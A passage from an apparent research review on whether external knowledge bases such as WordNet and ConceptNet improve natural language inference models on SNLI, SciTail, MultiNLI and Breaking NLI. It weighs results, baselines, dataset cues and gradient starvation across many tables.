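| ExBERT | ConceptNet | SNLI | 90.5 to 90.8 | 91.5 | +0.7 to +1.0 |
| ExBERT | ConceptNet | SciTail | 92.5 | 95.2 | +2.7 |
| ExBERT | Aristo Tuple | SciTail | 92.5 | 95.9 | +3.4 |

### Weak baselines

The scores in the "without" column come from other groups' publications. Neither study reports retraining the plain model under its own conditions, so the differences in the table cannot be attributed strictly to knowledge.

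This matters most for ESIM on SciTail. Khot and colleagues got 70.6% with it, the same score as a 20-parameter model that only measured word overlap. Wang and colleagues used match-LSTM, a text model that follows nearly the same steps as ESIM but only in one direction, and got 84.2% on SciTail without external knowledge. So ESIM's low score is probably due more to a poor training run or unsuitable settings than to missing facts, and BiCAM's best score of 78.6% is still well below what a similar text model achieved alone.

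DAM's score on SciTail without external knowledge also depends on who trained it. It got 72.3% in Khot and colleagues' experiments, 74.3% in the NSnet study and 76.6% in Kapanipathi and colleagues' experiments. BiCAM's gain with ConceptNet is 4.5 points over the lowest of these scores but 0.2 points over the highest.

The way BiCAM combines facts with sentences also made a large difference. With ESIM and Aristo Tuple on SciTail, accuracy was 72.5% when the network added the two vectors, 74.6% when it placed them side by side, and 78.6% with bilinear fusion. Gajbhiye and colleagues gave the simpler methods extra layers to check whether the number of parameters explained the difference, and it didn't seem to. They did not check whether the facts were responsible, which one could do by giving the same network triples retrieved for a different sentence pair. Any improvement that remained would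 have to come from the added network.

Neither the BiCAM study nor the ExBERT study reports such a control. In Weissenborn and colleagues' experiments, a similar control accounted for most of the apparent benefit of ConceptNet. The BiCAM study mentions that non-specific knowledge lowered accuracy, but gives no figures. It also describes an SNLI pair about a red truck and a blue building, for which the retrieved triples only listed colors as antonyms of each other. BiCAM misclassified this pair, which plain ESIM got right. Irrelevant facts can evidently do harm, but this doesn't show how much of the overall gain comes from relevant ones.

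### The same model with and without knowledge

Three other studies trained their own text models on SciTail, and their gains are smaller.

NSnet splits a hypothesis into simpler statements and checks each one against both the premise and Aristo Tuple. Kang and colleagues show why outside knowledge is needed with a premise that calls the aorta "a large blood vessel". A model might match that phrase to "major artery" or to "major vein", and it needs outside knowledge to tell which is right. NSnet scored 77.9%, compared with 74.3% for DAM. The fact lookup helped, but less than a simple measure of word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Removing the lookup lowered NSnet's accuracy by 2.1 points, while removing the overlap measure lowered it by 3.2.

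ConSeqNet, the system of Wang and colleagues, runs two networks side by side. Match-LSTM reads the words, while the other network finds words and phrases with entries in ConceptNet and compares vectors computed from that graph. Adding the second network raised accuracy on SciTail's test set from 84.2% to 85.2%, or about 21 more correct answers out of 2,126. When Wang and colleagues instead gave match-LSTM the five WordNet relations from KIM, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The same relations had added 0.6 points to ESIM on SNLI, so this type of knowledge did not help more on SciTail.

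Wang and colleagues also compared knowledge sources on the development set, using a variant of ConSeqNet:

| Knowledge source | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (text only) | 88.5 |
| ConceptNet | 88.6 |
| WordNet | 87.6 |
| DBpedia (facts from Wikipedia) | 87.3 |

The researchers concluded that ConceptNet was the most suitable source, but the comparison was uneven because ConceptNet came with ready-made vectors, while they had to compute vectors for the other two with a method called TransH. When they used TransH for ConceptNet as well, it scored 87.6%, the same as WordNet. ConceptNet may therefore have ranked first because of its vectors more than its facts.

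Wang and colleagues also argued that knowledge could help more than the combined scores suggest, because always choosing whichever of the text and graph networks was right would raise accuracy to as much as 93.1%. In that calculation, the graph network correctly labeled almost 40% of the examples the text network got wrong. But SciTail has only two labels, so a coin toss would correctly label about half of those examples, which would give an accuracy of about 94%. The 93.1% figure is therefore not evidence that the graph contributes useful knowledge.

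The third study is the one by Kapanipathi and colleagues, who added the same knowledge system, KES, to four text models. KES finds the concepts in a pair, adds their neighbors from ConceptNet, filters out weakly connected ones and encodes the remaining graph. These are its knowledge gains in percentage points:

| Text model | SNLI | MultiNLI | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| match-LSTM | +0.34 | +0.35 | −0.32 |
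| match-LSTM with BERT vectors | +0.19 | −1.23 | +1.55 |
| HBMP, a layered BiLSTM | −0.77 | −0.85 | +2.12 |
| DAM | +6.28 | +7.04 | −4.14 |

With external knowledge, DAM improves a lot on SNLI and gets much worse on SciTail, the opposite of BiCAM's pattern. The SNLI gain probably comes from a weak baseline, since DAM without knowledge scored only 79.3% there, seven points below its published score. Kapanipathi and colleagues suggested that high word overlap between premises and hypotheses caused the loss on SciTail, but overlap is about equally high in SNLI.

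Without DAM, the average gain is 1.1 points on SciTail and about −0.1 on SNLI. Kapanipathi and colleagues also ran ConSeqNet on the crowd-written datasets, where it lost 0.3 points on SNLI and 0.4 on MultiNLI. So there is some sign that knowledge helps more on SciTail, but the difference is closer to one or two points than seven.

These small differences are also uncertain because SciTail's 2,126 test pairs come from just 171 questions, about a dozen pairs each. If a model handles one question badly, it can get many pairs wrong.

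### How many triples help?

Gajbhiye and colleagues base their argument about narrow wording mainly on another experiment. In both studies, they varied the number of triples given to the model and recorded which number gave the highest accuracy.

| Model | SNLI, ConceptNet | SciTail, ConceptNet | SciTail, Aristo Tuple |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiCAM with DAM | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| BiCAM with ESIM | 7 | 15 | 11 |
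| ExBERT | 11 | 15 | 7 |

In the BiCAM study, Gajbhiye and colleagues attributed the lower peaks on SNLI to its "limited linguistic variation" and short sentences. They gave two explanations for SciTail's higher peaks. One was that its sentences are more complex, and the other, which is unrelated to wording, was that its training set is small, so the model needs more triples to make up for missing knowledge.

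The peaks also moved when only the knowledge source changed. On the same SciTail sentences, ExBERT did best with 15 facts from ConceptNet but with 7 from Aristo Tuple, which is below its best number on SNLI. Gajbhiye and colleagues reasonably suggest that fewer specialized science facts are enough because they are more useful. If so, a low peak can mean that the facts are good, and SNLI's low peaks don't necessarily mean that its sentences are poor.

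On SNLI, accuracy fell after the peak as the limit on triples rose. If short sentences had run out of matching facts, accuracy should have leveled off, since a higher limit would have changed nothing. The models were still receiving more triples, and the extra ones made them worse. This points to noisy retrieval as much as to narrow wording.

Kapanipathi and colleagues' counts are a more direct check on whether SNLI's sentences give access to fewer facts. The table shows how many ConceptNet concepts a pair mentions on average, and how many KES adds with its loosest and strictest filters.

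| Dataset | Concepts mentioned | Added, loosest filter | Added, strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 11.5 | 19.8 | 3.2 |
| MultiNLI | 17.5 | 16.2 | 2.1 |
| SciTail | 17.7 | 10.1 | 3.0 |

SNLI's short pairs mention fewer concepts, as Gajbhiye and colleagues would expect, but they lead to at least as many new ones, because captions use everyday words that have many links in ConceptNet. "Girl" alone has more than 1,000 neighbors. Many of these links are surely useless for deciding a label, but a shortage of facts does not seem to be SNLI's problem.

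### What else differs between SNLI and SciTail?

Even a reliable difference in gains would be hard to attribute to wording, because the datasets differ in many other ways. SciTail covers science, has no contradiction label, and has 23,596 training pairs, compared with about 550,000 in SNLI.

Other improvements to BERT also raise accuracy more on SciTail than on SNLI. The first three rows below are from an earlier study that Gajbhiye and colleagues used for comparison.

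| Model | SNLI (%) | SciTail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.8 | 92.5 |
| BERT-large, a bigger network | 91.0 (+0.2) | 94.4 (+1.9) |
| MT-DNN, trained on several tasks | 91.1 (+0.3) | 94.1 (+1.6) |
| ExBERT with ConceptNet | 91.5 (+0.7) | 95.2 (+2.7) |

ExBERT gained about four times as much on SciTail as on SNLI, but the ratio was even higher for the two models without a knowledge graph. A bigger network may store more facts, so SciTail may still require more knowledge, but the comparison shows that models can gain more on SciTail than on SNLI without added triples. Older models also improved on SciTail without them. Khot and colleagues' DGEM, which used the grammatical structure of the hypothesis and no outside facts, scored 77.3% on SciTail, five points above DAM and the same as BiCAM with DAM and Aristo Tuple.

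Dataset size probably explains part of the difference. In Kang and colleagues' AdvEntuRe experiments, generated training pairs added nothing when the model had all of SNLI, but pairs generated from WordNet alone added 2.3 points when it had 5% of SNLI, which is slightly more data than SciTail has. On SciTail, all the AdvEntuRe methods together added 4.7 points. Some of that gain may not have come from external knowledge, because the methods include a network that learns from the training data to generate new sentences. Still, cutting SNLI to about SciTail's size closes much of the gap between the gains on the two datasets without changing how SNLI's sentences were written.

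The comparison also can't separate the effect of narrow wording from that of cues. In hypothesis-only tests, Poliak and colleagues found cues in both datasets, but much weaker ones in SciTail. If knowledge helps more on SciTail, the reason could be its weaker cues, its more varied premises, or both. SciTail's hypotheses are also narrowly worded, so it isn't a clean example of varied wording.

MultiNLI is more useful for distinguishing the explanations. It is nearly as large as SNLI and has substantial cues, but it draws on ten genres instead of photo captions. If narrow wording were the main obstacle, knowledge should help clearly more on MultiNLI than on SNLI. ConSeqNet did slightly worse on MultiNLI with knowledge than without it, KES gave mixed results, and the gain never exceeded one point in the earlier experiments with ESIM and pretrained vectors. These results fit an explanation based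 on cues or the amount of training data better than one based on wording. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train the same model on two datasets that match in size, labels and topic but differ in variety of wording.

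## Does knowledge help on a test built to require it?

Glockner and colleagues built a new test set, Breaking NLI, for models trained on SNLI. It has 8,193 pairs in which the label depends on how two words are related. On these pairs, adding WordNet to ESIM raised accuracy by about 18 points, compared with less than one point on SNLI's own test set.

### One word at a time

Every premise in Breaking NLI is a caption from SNLI's training set, and the hypothesis is the same caption with one word or short phrase replaced. "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction because SNLI assumes both sentences describe the same event. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gives an entailment. Replacing "wine" with "champagne" gives a neutral pair, because the couple in the caption may be drinking some other wine. Glockner and colleagues aimed only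 for entailments and contradictions, so the few neutral pairs are a by-product.

Most of the replacement words came from websites for English learners, which group words by topic, such as drinks, rooms or vegetables. Glockner and colleagues also added opposites from WordNet. For countries, they chose pairs with something in common, such as Japan and China, or Argentina and Spain.

Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data. "Portugal" occurs in one training pair and "man" in 248,051, while the median replacement word occurs in about 150. A model that gets a pair wrong has therefore trained on both words but lacks the relation between them, as in the wheat and corn example.

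Some replacements produced nonsense, such as changing "Jordan" to "Syria" in a caption about Michael Jordan. The researchers discarded a sentence if the new word created a two-word sequence that occurs fewer than 10 times in Wikipedia. Three crowd workers then judged whether the sentences in each remaining pair described the same event, whether the hypothesis added information, and whether it was ungrammatical. A pair was a contradiction if most workers thought the events differed. Otherwise it was neutral if the hypothesis added something, and an entailment if it didn't.

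The pairs are easy for people, whose accuracy Glockner and colleagues estimate at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI. The workers' writing habits should matter much less, because no one wrote a hypothesis to fit a label. But the two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words, which in SNLI is a sign of entailment, so a model that relies on word overlap will do badly on the contradictions.

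### Half a point or 18 points

Glockner and colleagues tested three models without external knowledge: ESIM, DAM, and Residual Encoder, which encodes each sentence separately. They also tested KIM, which adds WordNet relations to ESIM. The last two columns show accuracy on Breaking NLI when the training data also included MultiNLI or SciTail.

| Model | SNLI (%) | Breaking NLI (%) | With MultiNLI (%) | With SciTail (%) |
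|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 | 49.0 |
| Residual Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 | 60.1 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 | 67.7 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | not reported | not reported |
| WordNet rule | not reported | 85.8 | – | – |

The WordNet rule involves no training. It looks up only the original word and its replacement, ignoring the rest of the sentence. It predicts entailment if the two are synonyms or the new word is more general, neutral if the new word is more specific, and contradiction if the words are opposites or share a more general term no more than two links away. Any pair without one of these relations counts as an error.

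The 18-point gain is good evidence that KIM gained so little on SNLI because the test didn't require knowledge from WordNet, not because KIM had failed to capture that knowledge. Adding MultiNLI's labeled data almost doubled the training set and raised ESIM's accuracy by 9.3 points, about half the gain from WordNet.

### Countries, ordinals and planets

The gain from WordNet varied greatly by topic. These are the scores for every category, with the number of pairs in each:

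| Category | Example | Pairs | ESIM (%) | KIM (%) | WordNet rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | loves, dislikes | 1,147 | 70.4 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 894 | 99.7 | 92.1 | 70.5 |
| Cardinals | five, seven | 759 | 75.5 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| Nationalities | Greek, Italian | 755 | 35.9 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
| Drinks | lemonade, beer | 731 | 63.7 | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| Antonyms from WordNet | sitting, standing | 706 | 74.6 | 78.8 | 94.5 |
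| Colors | red, blue | 699 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Ordinals | fifth, 16th | 663 | 21.0 | 56.6 | 40.7 |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 613 | 25.4 | 70.8 | 100.0 |
| Rooms | kitchen, bathroom | 595 | 69.4 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Materials | stone, glass | 397 | 89.7 | 98.7 | 75.3 |
| Vegetables | tomato, potato | 109 | 31.2 | 79.8 | 86.2 |
| Instruments | harmonica, harp | 65 | 90.8 | 96.9 | 67.7 |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 60 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

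Nationalities, drinks, ordinals and countries make up a third of the pairs but account for about 70% of KIM's net gain. ESIM did poorly on three of these four categories but already did well on colors, which are common in photo captions.

ESIM scores nearly perfectly on synonyms but may not recognize them. Glockner and colleagues suggest that models get these pairs right because the two sentences share so many words, and ESIM tends to label such pairs as entailment whether or not they are. Synonyms are the only category in which KIM did worse than ESIM.

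KIM failed on planets for a different reason. WordNet contains the relevant facts, since the rule got all 60 pairs right, but KIM got only three. *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined a similar error on a sentence pair in which "South Korean" became "North Korean". WordNet lists north and south as sister terms, but KIM put too little weight on that pair of words when it aligned the sentences.

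Countries and ordinals are hard partly because their word vectors are similar. Glockner and colleagues grouped the contradictions by the similarity of the two words' pretrained vectors, where 1 is the maximum. DAM, which doesn't adjust these vectors during training, got 46.2% right when the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 20.2% when it was above 0.9.

ESIM adjusts its word vectors, so it can learn from training examples that two similar words exclude each other. To check this, Glockner and colleagues counted how many contradictory training pairs had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis.

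| Contradictory training pairs with both words | ESIM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 |
| 1–4 | 70.6 |
| 5–9 | 91.4 |
| 10–49 | 92.1 |
| 50–99 | 97.5 |
| 100 or more | 98.5 |

With five or more examples, ESIM got over 90% right without WordNet. The table may exaggerate the effect of repetition, because word pairs that often occur together also tend to be common words from easy topics. Still, it suggests why WordNet added so little on SNLI. If the words that determine the labels of SNLI's test pairs have usually appeared together in training, ESIM has already learned most of the relevant information in WordNet. Glockner and colleagues call this a very inefficient way to learn simple facts about words, since a model needs separate examples for each pair.

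### Always answering "contradiction"

Breaking NLI has a serious weakness as a measure of accuracy because its labels are imbalanced, with 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and only 47 neutral pairs. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than KIM or the WordNet rule. Glockner and colleagues warned about this imbalance and advised against using the set for training or as a main test of NLI.

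Always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4% on this test. Models trained on SNLI can't learn this imbalance from their training data, so a lower score isn't a sign that they are poor models. But any change that makes a model answer "contradiction" more often will look like an improvement, so separate scores for each label are needed to check whether a gain is real.

Li and colleagues reported such scores from their own tests. ESIM labeled 99.4% of the entailments correctly but only 46.6% of the contradictions. Only 22.6% of its "entailment" answers were right, so it must have given that answer for about half of the test set. KIM labeled 97.3% of the entailments and 79.0% of the contradictions correctly.

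Most of KIM's gain over ESIM is real. If entailments and contradictions count equally, KIM scores 88.2% and ESIM 73.0%, a gain of 15 points, while a program that always answers "contradiction" scores 50%. Changing half of ESIM's non-contradiction answers to "contradiction" at random would have raised its overall accuracy by about 17 points, roughly the gain Glockner and colleagues measured for WordNet, but ESIM would then have got about half of the entailments wrong. KIM was only two points less accurate than ESIM on entailments.

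However, only 32 of the 982 entailment pairs test whether a model has learned the direction of a relation, for example that a dog is an animal but an animal needn't be a dog. Li and colleagues checked every pair and found that the rest were paraphrases, in which each sentence entails the other. They swapped the premise and hypothesis in the 32 pairs, so that "entailment" was no longer correct. The share of "entailment" predictions fell by 78 percentage points for KIM and by 25 for ESIM. This suggests that KIM had learned the direction as well, although 32 pairs is a small sample.

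We can learn almost nothing from the neutral pairs. KIM got about six of the 47 right and ESIM about three, and some of the labels are inconsistent. For example, one caption describes a market seller surrounded by onions, eggs, tomatoes and beans. The gold label is neutral when the tomatoes are replaced with carrots, but contradiction when they are replaced with pumpkins.

Accuracy on this test also depends heavily on who trained the model. Li and colleagues' figures for the three labels work out to an overall accuracy of about 53% for ESIM and 81% for KIM, compared with 65.6% and 83.5% in the original study. They wrote that their models matched published performance, so two versions of ESIM that do about equally well on ordinary data can apparently differ by a dozen points on this test. A gain of a few points from external knowledge could therefore easily be chance.

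### Other ways to add the knowledge

Li and Sethy (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, added the same five WordNet relations to Transformers, the type of network that includes BERT. A Transformer compares words several times in parallel, and each comparison is called a head. A head scores two words by multiplying their vectors by learned matrices L and R and taking the product of the results. Li and Sethy assigned each relation to a different head and added a constant b when two words had that relation:

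score(w₁, w₂) = (L w₁) · (R w₂) + b

If the words don't have the relation, b is left out. KIM similarly adds a constant when aligning words, but the constant is the same for every relation. In this method, later layers can distinguish synonyms from opposites by which head aligned them. It adds no parameters, so the gain can't come from a larger network.

With WordNet, a small model with two layers of attention between the sentences improved from 54.1% to 79.4% on Breaking NLI and from 87.2% to 88.5% on SNLI. BERT improved from 91.1% to 94.1% on Breaking NLI, equal to the human estimate, but lost 0.4 points on SNLI. Li and Sethy noted that most of the improvement came from contradictions, while accuracy on entailments did not fall much. Between their best small models without and with WordNet, which had different numbers of layers, accuracy rose from 41% to 80% on contradictions and fell from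 98% to 92% on entailments. BERT's accuracy rose from 91% to 94% on contradictions and from 96% to 97% on entailments.

BERT's three-point gain is less certain than the small model's. Li and colleagues' figures imply that their BERT scored about 93% without WordNet, two points higher than Li and Sethy's. When Li and Sethy also trained on MultiNLI, the gain shrank to 0.7 points.

The small model also had to learn how to use the relations. Adding them only at test time raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 51.0%, while the best model that had them during both training and testing reached 81.3%. When Li and Sethy removed them after training, accuracy fell to 57.2% on Breaking NLI, and from 88.5% to 79.6% on SNLI.

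Kapanipathi and colleagues used Breaking NLI as their main test because of their concern about artifacts in the other datasets. Their system, KES, filters the ConceptNet neighbors of a pair's concepts with Personalized PageRank, a method that repeatedly passes scores along the links of a graph:

R′ = (1 − α) A R + α p

R holds the current scores, and A spreads each concept's score among its neighbors. The list p gives equal shares to the concepts in the two sentences and nothing to the others, and α sets how much of the score returns to those concepts in each round. A neighbor linked to several of them gets a high score. KES drops added concepts that score below a threshold, then uses a graph network to combine each remaining concept's vector with those of its neighbors. A classifier receives a summary of the graph together with the text model's output.

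KES raised accuracy on Breaking NLI with all four text models, although it had lowered accuracy in five of the 12 comparisons on SNLI, MultiNLI and SciTail. But it is unclear what KES learned. Its graph network treated all ConceptNet links alike, so it had no direct information about whether a link meant "synonym" or "antonym", although the concepts' vectors may have contained some. Kapanipathi and colleagues did not report scores for each label, and all the accuracies they reported are below 87.4%, so a general shift toward "contradiction" could explain part of the gain.

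*KETM* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) takes its knowledge from dictionary definitions. It looks up the words of both sentences in Wiktionary and uses the first definition of each. The same network compares the two sentences and the two sets of definitions, and a learned gate controls how much the definitions affect the result. For example, Wiktionary defines a saxophone as a musical instrument, which helps when the premise mentions a saxophone and the hypothesis mentions only an instrument.

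The definitions raised KETM's accuracy from 87.7% to 91.2% on Breaking NLI and from 88.9% to 89.5% on SNLI. ESIM seemed to gain much more, going from 65.8% to 78.8% on Breaking NLI. However, Jiang and colleagues appear to have taken the lower ESIM score from earlier work instead of training the model themselves, which matters because ESIM's score varies so much between studies.

The table compares the gains on the two tests, in percentage points. All the models were trained on SNLI.

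| Knowledge | Model | Gain on SNLI | Gain on Breaking NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet (KIM) | ESIM | +0.7 | +17.9 |
| WordNet in attention heads | Small two-layer model | +1.3 | +25.3 |
| WordNet in attention heads | BERT | −0.4 | +3.0 |
| ConceptNet (KES) | match-LSTM | +0.3 | +13.6 |
| ConceptNet (KES) | match-LSTM with BERT vectors | +0.2 | +18.2 |
| ConceptNet (KES) | HBMP | −0.8 | +3.3 |
| ConceptNet (KES) | DAM | +6.3 | +8.5 |
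| ConceptNet (ConSeqNet) | match-LSTM | −0.3 | −4.0 |
| Wiktionary | ESIM | +0.7 | +13.0 |
| Wiktionary | KETM | +0.6 | +3.5 |

Knowledge helped more on Breaking NLI in every row except ConSeqNet's. Kapanipathi and colleagues ran that comparison and called the drop surprising, but did not explain it. The pattern is too consistent to be an accident of one system, even if several of the figures are unreliable.

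Models can also do well on the test without WordNet. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a network called RE2 scored 80.9% without added definitions or relations, almost as high as KIM. Li and colleagues tested another network that learned only from SNLI and ordinary word vectors. It labeled 73.2% of the contradictions correctly, compared with 46.6% for ESIM, so ESIM's low score was partly due to its own weaknesses. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) confirmed that BERT, which doesn't use WordNet, also beat KIM. BERT had presumably learned many of the same relations from its original training text.

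### Does the test favor WordNet?

Fadnis, Talamadupula and colleagues (2019), in *Path-Based Contextualization of Knowledge Graphs for Textual Entailment*, argued that Breaking NLI gives KIM an "unfair advantage" because the test's pairs depend on the kinds of relations that WordNet records. They made a similar complaint about KES, which looks only at direct neighbors, because many of the test's word pairs, such as red and blue, are linked directly in ConceptNet. Their own system, which follows longer paths through ConceptNet, scored between 65.1% and 74.0% depending on the settings, compared with 65.1% for the text model alone and 78.7% for KES.

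The objection is partly right. KIM's five relations closely match the ways Glockner and colleagues chose replacement words, and the WordNet rule scores 85.8% without reading the sentences. But Fadnis and colleagues overstate it by saying that a linguistic knowledge base generated the test. Most of the words came from websites for language learners, and only one category, with 706 pairs, consists of opposites taken from WordNet. KIM gained 4.2 points on that category, compared with 16.1 on the other antonyms. KETM, which uses only definitions and no labeled relations, also improved.

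A fairer criticism is that the test covers a small part of what NLI requires. Knowing that Mexico is not Peru is enough to solve a Breaking NLI pair, because the two sentences are otherwise identical. SNLI's contradiction about the woman selling bamboo sticks depends on knowing that sellers take money, and WordNet's five relations don't include that kind of fact. We therefore can't use the 18-point gain to estimate how much knowledge would help on a version of SNLI without cues.

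Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, criticized the test for its limited variety of words and made a different kind of replacement test. They replaced a word that occurs in both sentences, such as "girl", with the same new word in both, so the label should stay the same. They used language models to generate the new words and kept only those at least as likely in context as the original.

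Models did about as well on individual rewritten pairs as on the originals. But their scores dropped substantially when they had to label most versions of a pair correctly to get credit for it. Solving these pairs doesn't require knowing how "girl" relates to the new word, so a missing dictionary fact can't explain the inconsistency.

Few researchers have run recent language models on Breaking NLI. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, gave ConceptNet relations to six small language models but used other tests. Their full method sorted the relations into groups, asked the model for an answer with each group, and used a decision tree trained on labeled pairs to choose among the answers. It raised accuracy on SNLI by 0.4 to 11.6 points, though the tree may account for much of the improvement. On a separate diagnostic test, simply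 listing ConceptNet's direct relations in the prompt changed accuracy by less than half a point for both models they examined.

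## How could cues and narrow wording keep the gain small, and what else could?

When Chen and colleagues added WordNet relations to ESIM, accuracy on SNLI rose by 0.6 points. On Breaking NLI, Glockner and colleagues measured a gain of about 18 points from the same relations. Any explanation of the small gain also has to fit the large one. Researchers who blame SNLI's data tend to mention cues and narrow wording together, but the data could limit the gain in at least four ways, and these predict different results:

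| How the data could limit the gain | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Cues already settle many test pairs | A larger gain on Hard pairs than on Easy ones |
| Cues leave the network little reason to learn to use facts | Models trained on SNLI that use facts badly on every test |
| Repeated word pairs teach the relations that WordNet lists | Gains mainly on word pairs missing from the training data |
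| Short, plain sentences match few useful facts | Small gains on SNLI's sentences, whatever the training |

### How many points can cues hide?

The overall gain is an average of the gains on Easy and Hard pairs, weighted by how common each is:

overall gain = (share of Easy pairs × gain on Easy) + (share of Hard pairs × gain on Hard)

The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues labeled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, so 67% of the pairs are Easy and 33% are Hard. If facts add three points on Hard pairs and nothing on Easy pairs, which the model already gets right from the cues, the overall gain is 0.67 × 0 + 0.33 × 3 = 0.99, or about one point.

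The choice of classifier makes little difference to the overall gain. Liu and colleagues trained one classifier on single words, which labeled 60.2% of SNLI correctly, and another on multi-word patterns, which labeled 64.4%. If the pairs a classifier mislabeled are counted as Hard, the same three-point gain on Hard pairs would add 1.2 points overall with the first classifier and 1.1 with the second.

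If the whole 0.6-point gain on SNLI came from Hard pairs, KIM gained 1.8 points on them, a tenth of its gain on Breaking NLI. An 18-point gain on Hard pairs would have raised the overall SNLI score by about six points. Cues can therefore make a gain look about three times smaller, but KIM's gain on Breaking NLI was 30 times its gain on SNLI. Most Hard pairs must depend on something other than WordNet's relations, or on relations that ESIM had already learned.

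The assumption that Easy pairs gain nothing from external knowledge is also too strict. ESIM got 7.4% of SNLI's Easy pairs wrong, or about 5% of the whole test set, and external facts could have corrected some of those errors.

On MultiNLI's matched test set, 46% of the pairs are Hard, so a three-point gain on Hard pairs would add 1.4 points overall. KIM's overall gain on this set was 0.4 points, slightly less than on SNLI. This doesn't fit the prediction, although differences this small could be due to chance.

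Scoring a knowledge-enhanced model on the Hard subset would be the most direct test. Gururangan and colleagues released the Hard subsets, but the three models they scored used no external knowledge. There seems to be no published Hard score for a model that does. The test would take little work, since KIM and ESIM already exist and SNLI's Hard subset has only about 3,200 pairs.

A small gain on Hard pairs could mean that the external facts were useless, or that they were useful but misleading cues outweighed them. The wording of the hypothesis in a Hard pair often points to the wrong label, and a model trained on SNLI has learned to rely on that wording.

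### Do cues stop a model from learning to use facts?

Cues could also limit the gain earlier, during training, through shortcut learning, in which a network learns an easy pattern that works on its training data instead of the intended ability. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) compares this to Hans, a horse that became famous in 1904 for seeming to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof, but he was reacting to unconscious signals from his trainer.

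One pattern can crowd out another because of how a network learns. Training reduces the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The network computes p from a score for each label, and the slope of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is −(1 − p). A training pair therefore pushes that score up in proportion to 1 − p, which shrinks as p rises.

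Before training, p is about 1/3 and the push is 0.67. Suppose the network then learns that 84% of hypotheses with "sleeping" are contradictions, and gives that label a probability of 0.84. The push from each of those contradictions is now only 0.16, which is three quarters smaller. That push is what would teach the network to use a relevant fact, such as the fact that nobody can sleep and run at once.

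This idea dates from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term "gradient starvation" to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. In its simplified setting, where one feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only some, the network learns the rarer feature much more slowly once it detects the common one.

The 2020 paper gives a more general definition. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data, and let z₂* be how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

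dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening feature 1 makes the trained network less responsive to feature 2. The researchers proved that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and learning one affects how the network learns the other. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that it behaves almost linearly.

They also showed the effect in a small experiment where a network had to separate two curved groups of points. At first, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the groups, it relied almost entirely on the horizontal position. Longer training and several standard remedies for overfitting did not change this. A penalty on large output scores did, because it kept the network from becoming so confident from one feature alone.

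In SNLI, cues are not clearly a stronger feature than external facts, for two reasons. First, each well-known cue is rare, whereas a relation such as "shares a more general term" covers millions of word pairs in WordNet, so the facts may not be the rarer feature. Second, cues sometimes fail. When a hypothesis with "sleeping" is not a contradiction, the network may give the correct label a probability of only 0.08, and the push is then 0.92, more than before it learned the cue. If a third of SNLI's training pairs are Hard, as in its test set, the network has about 180,000 of them to learn from.

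The results with KIM are stronger evidence against starvation. With only about 4,000 training pairs, KIM gained 10 points from WordNet. Trained on all of SNLI, including the cues, it scored 83.5% on Breaking NLI. In Weissenborn and colleagues' experiment, models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers when the researchers swapped "synonym" and "antonym" in the facts. All of these models learned to use facts even though their training data was full of cues.

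Cues could still have made the models worse at using external knowledge by letting them label training examples without it. KIM got only three of the 60 planet pairs right although WordNet has the relevant relations, so its training had not taught it to use them reliably. But none of these studies trained the same model on data with and without cues to see whether cues were the reason.

### What do repeated word pairs teach?

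On Breaking NLI, ESIM did well when the two words that decided the label had often appeared together in SNLI's contradictory training pairs, but it got only 40% right when they had never appeared together in those pairs.

A made-up example shows how this could explain both of KIM's gains. Suppose that 3% of SNLI's test pairs, or about 295, depend on a word pair that never occurs in training. At 40% accuracy, ESIM gets 118 of them right. If WordNet raises accuracy on these pairs to 60%, the model gets 59 more right, which adds 0.6 points to the overall score. On a test made up entirely of such pairs, the same improvement would add 20 points. KIM's real gains were 0.6 and 18 points. Measuring the true share of such pairs in SNLI would mean identifying the deciding words in every test pair.

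Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, tested the effect of unseen word pairs more directly. They took sentence pairs from the SNLI training set with two related words, one in each sentence, and swapped the words. For example, one premise described a soccer game at sunset, and its hypothesis described a basketball game at sunrise. After the swap, the soccer game was at sunrise and the basketball game at sunset, and the sentences still contradicted each other. All the words were in the models' training data, but some word pairs never appeared there in the swapped order.

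The researchers did this with opposites and with pairs in which one word is more general, such as "footbridge" and "bridge". Besides ESIM and DAM, they tested a conditional encoder, a simpler network that reads the premise and then the hypothesis. The table shows accuracy after the swap.

| Model | Opposites, all (%) | Opposites, unseen order (%) | General and specific, all (%) | General and specific, unseen order (%) |
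|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 93.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 | 69.4 |
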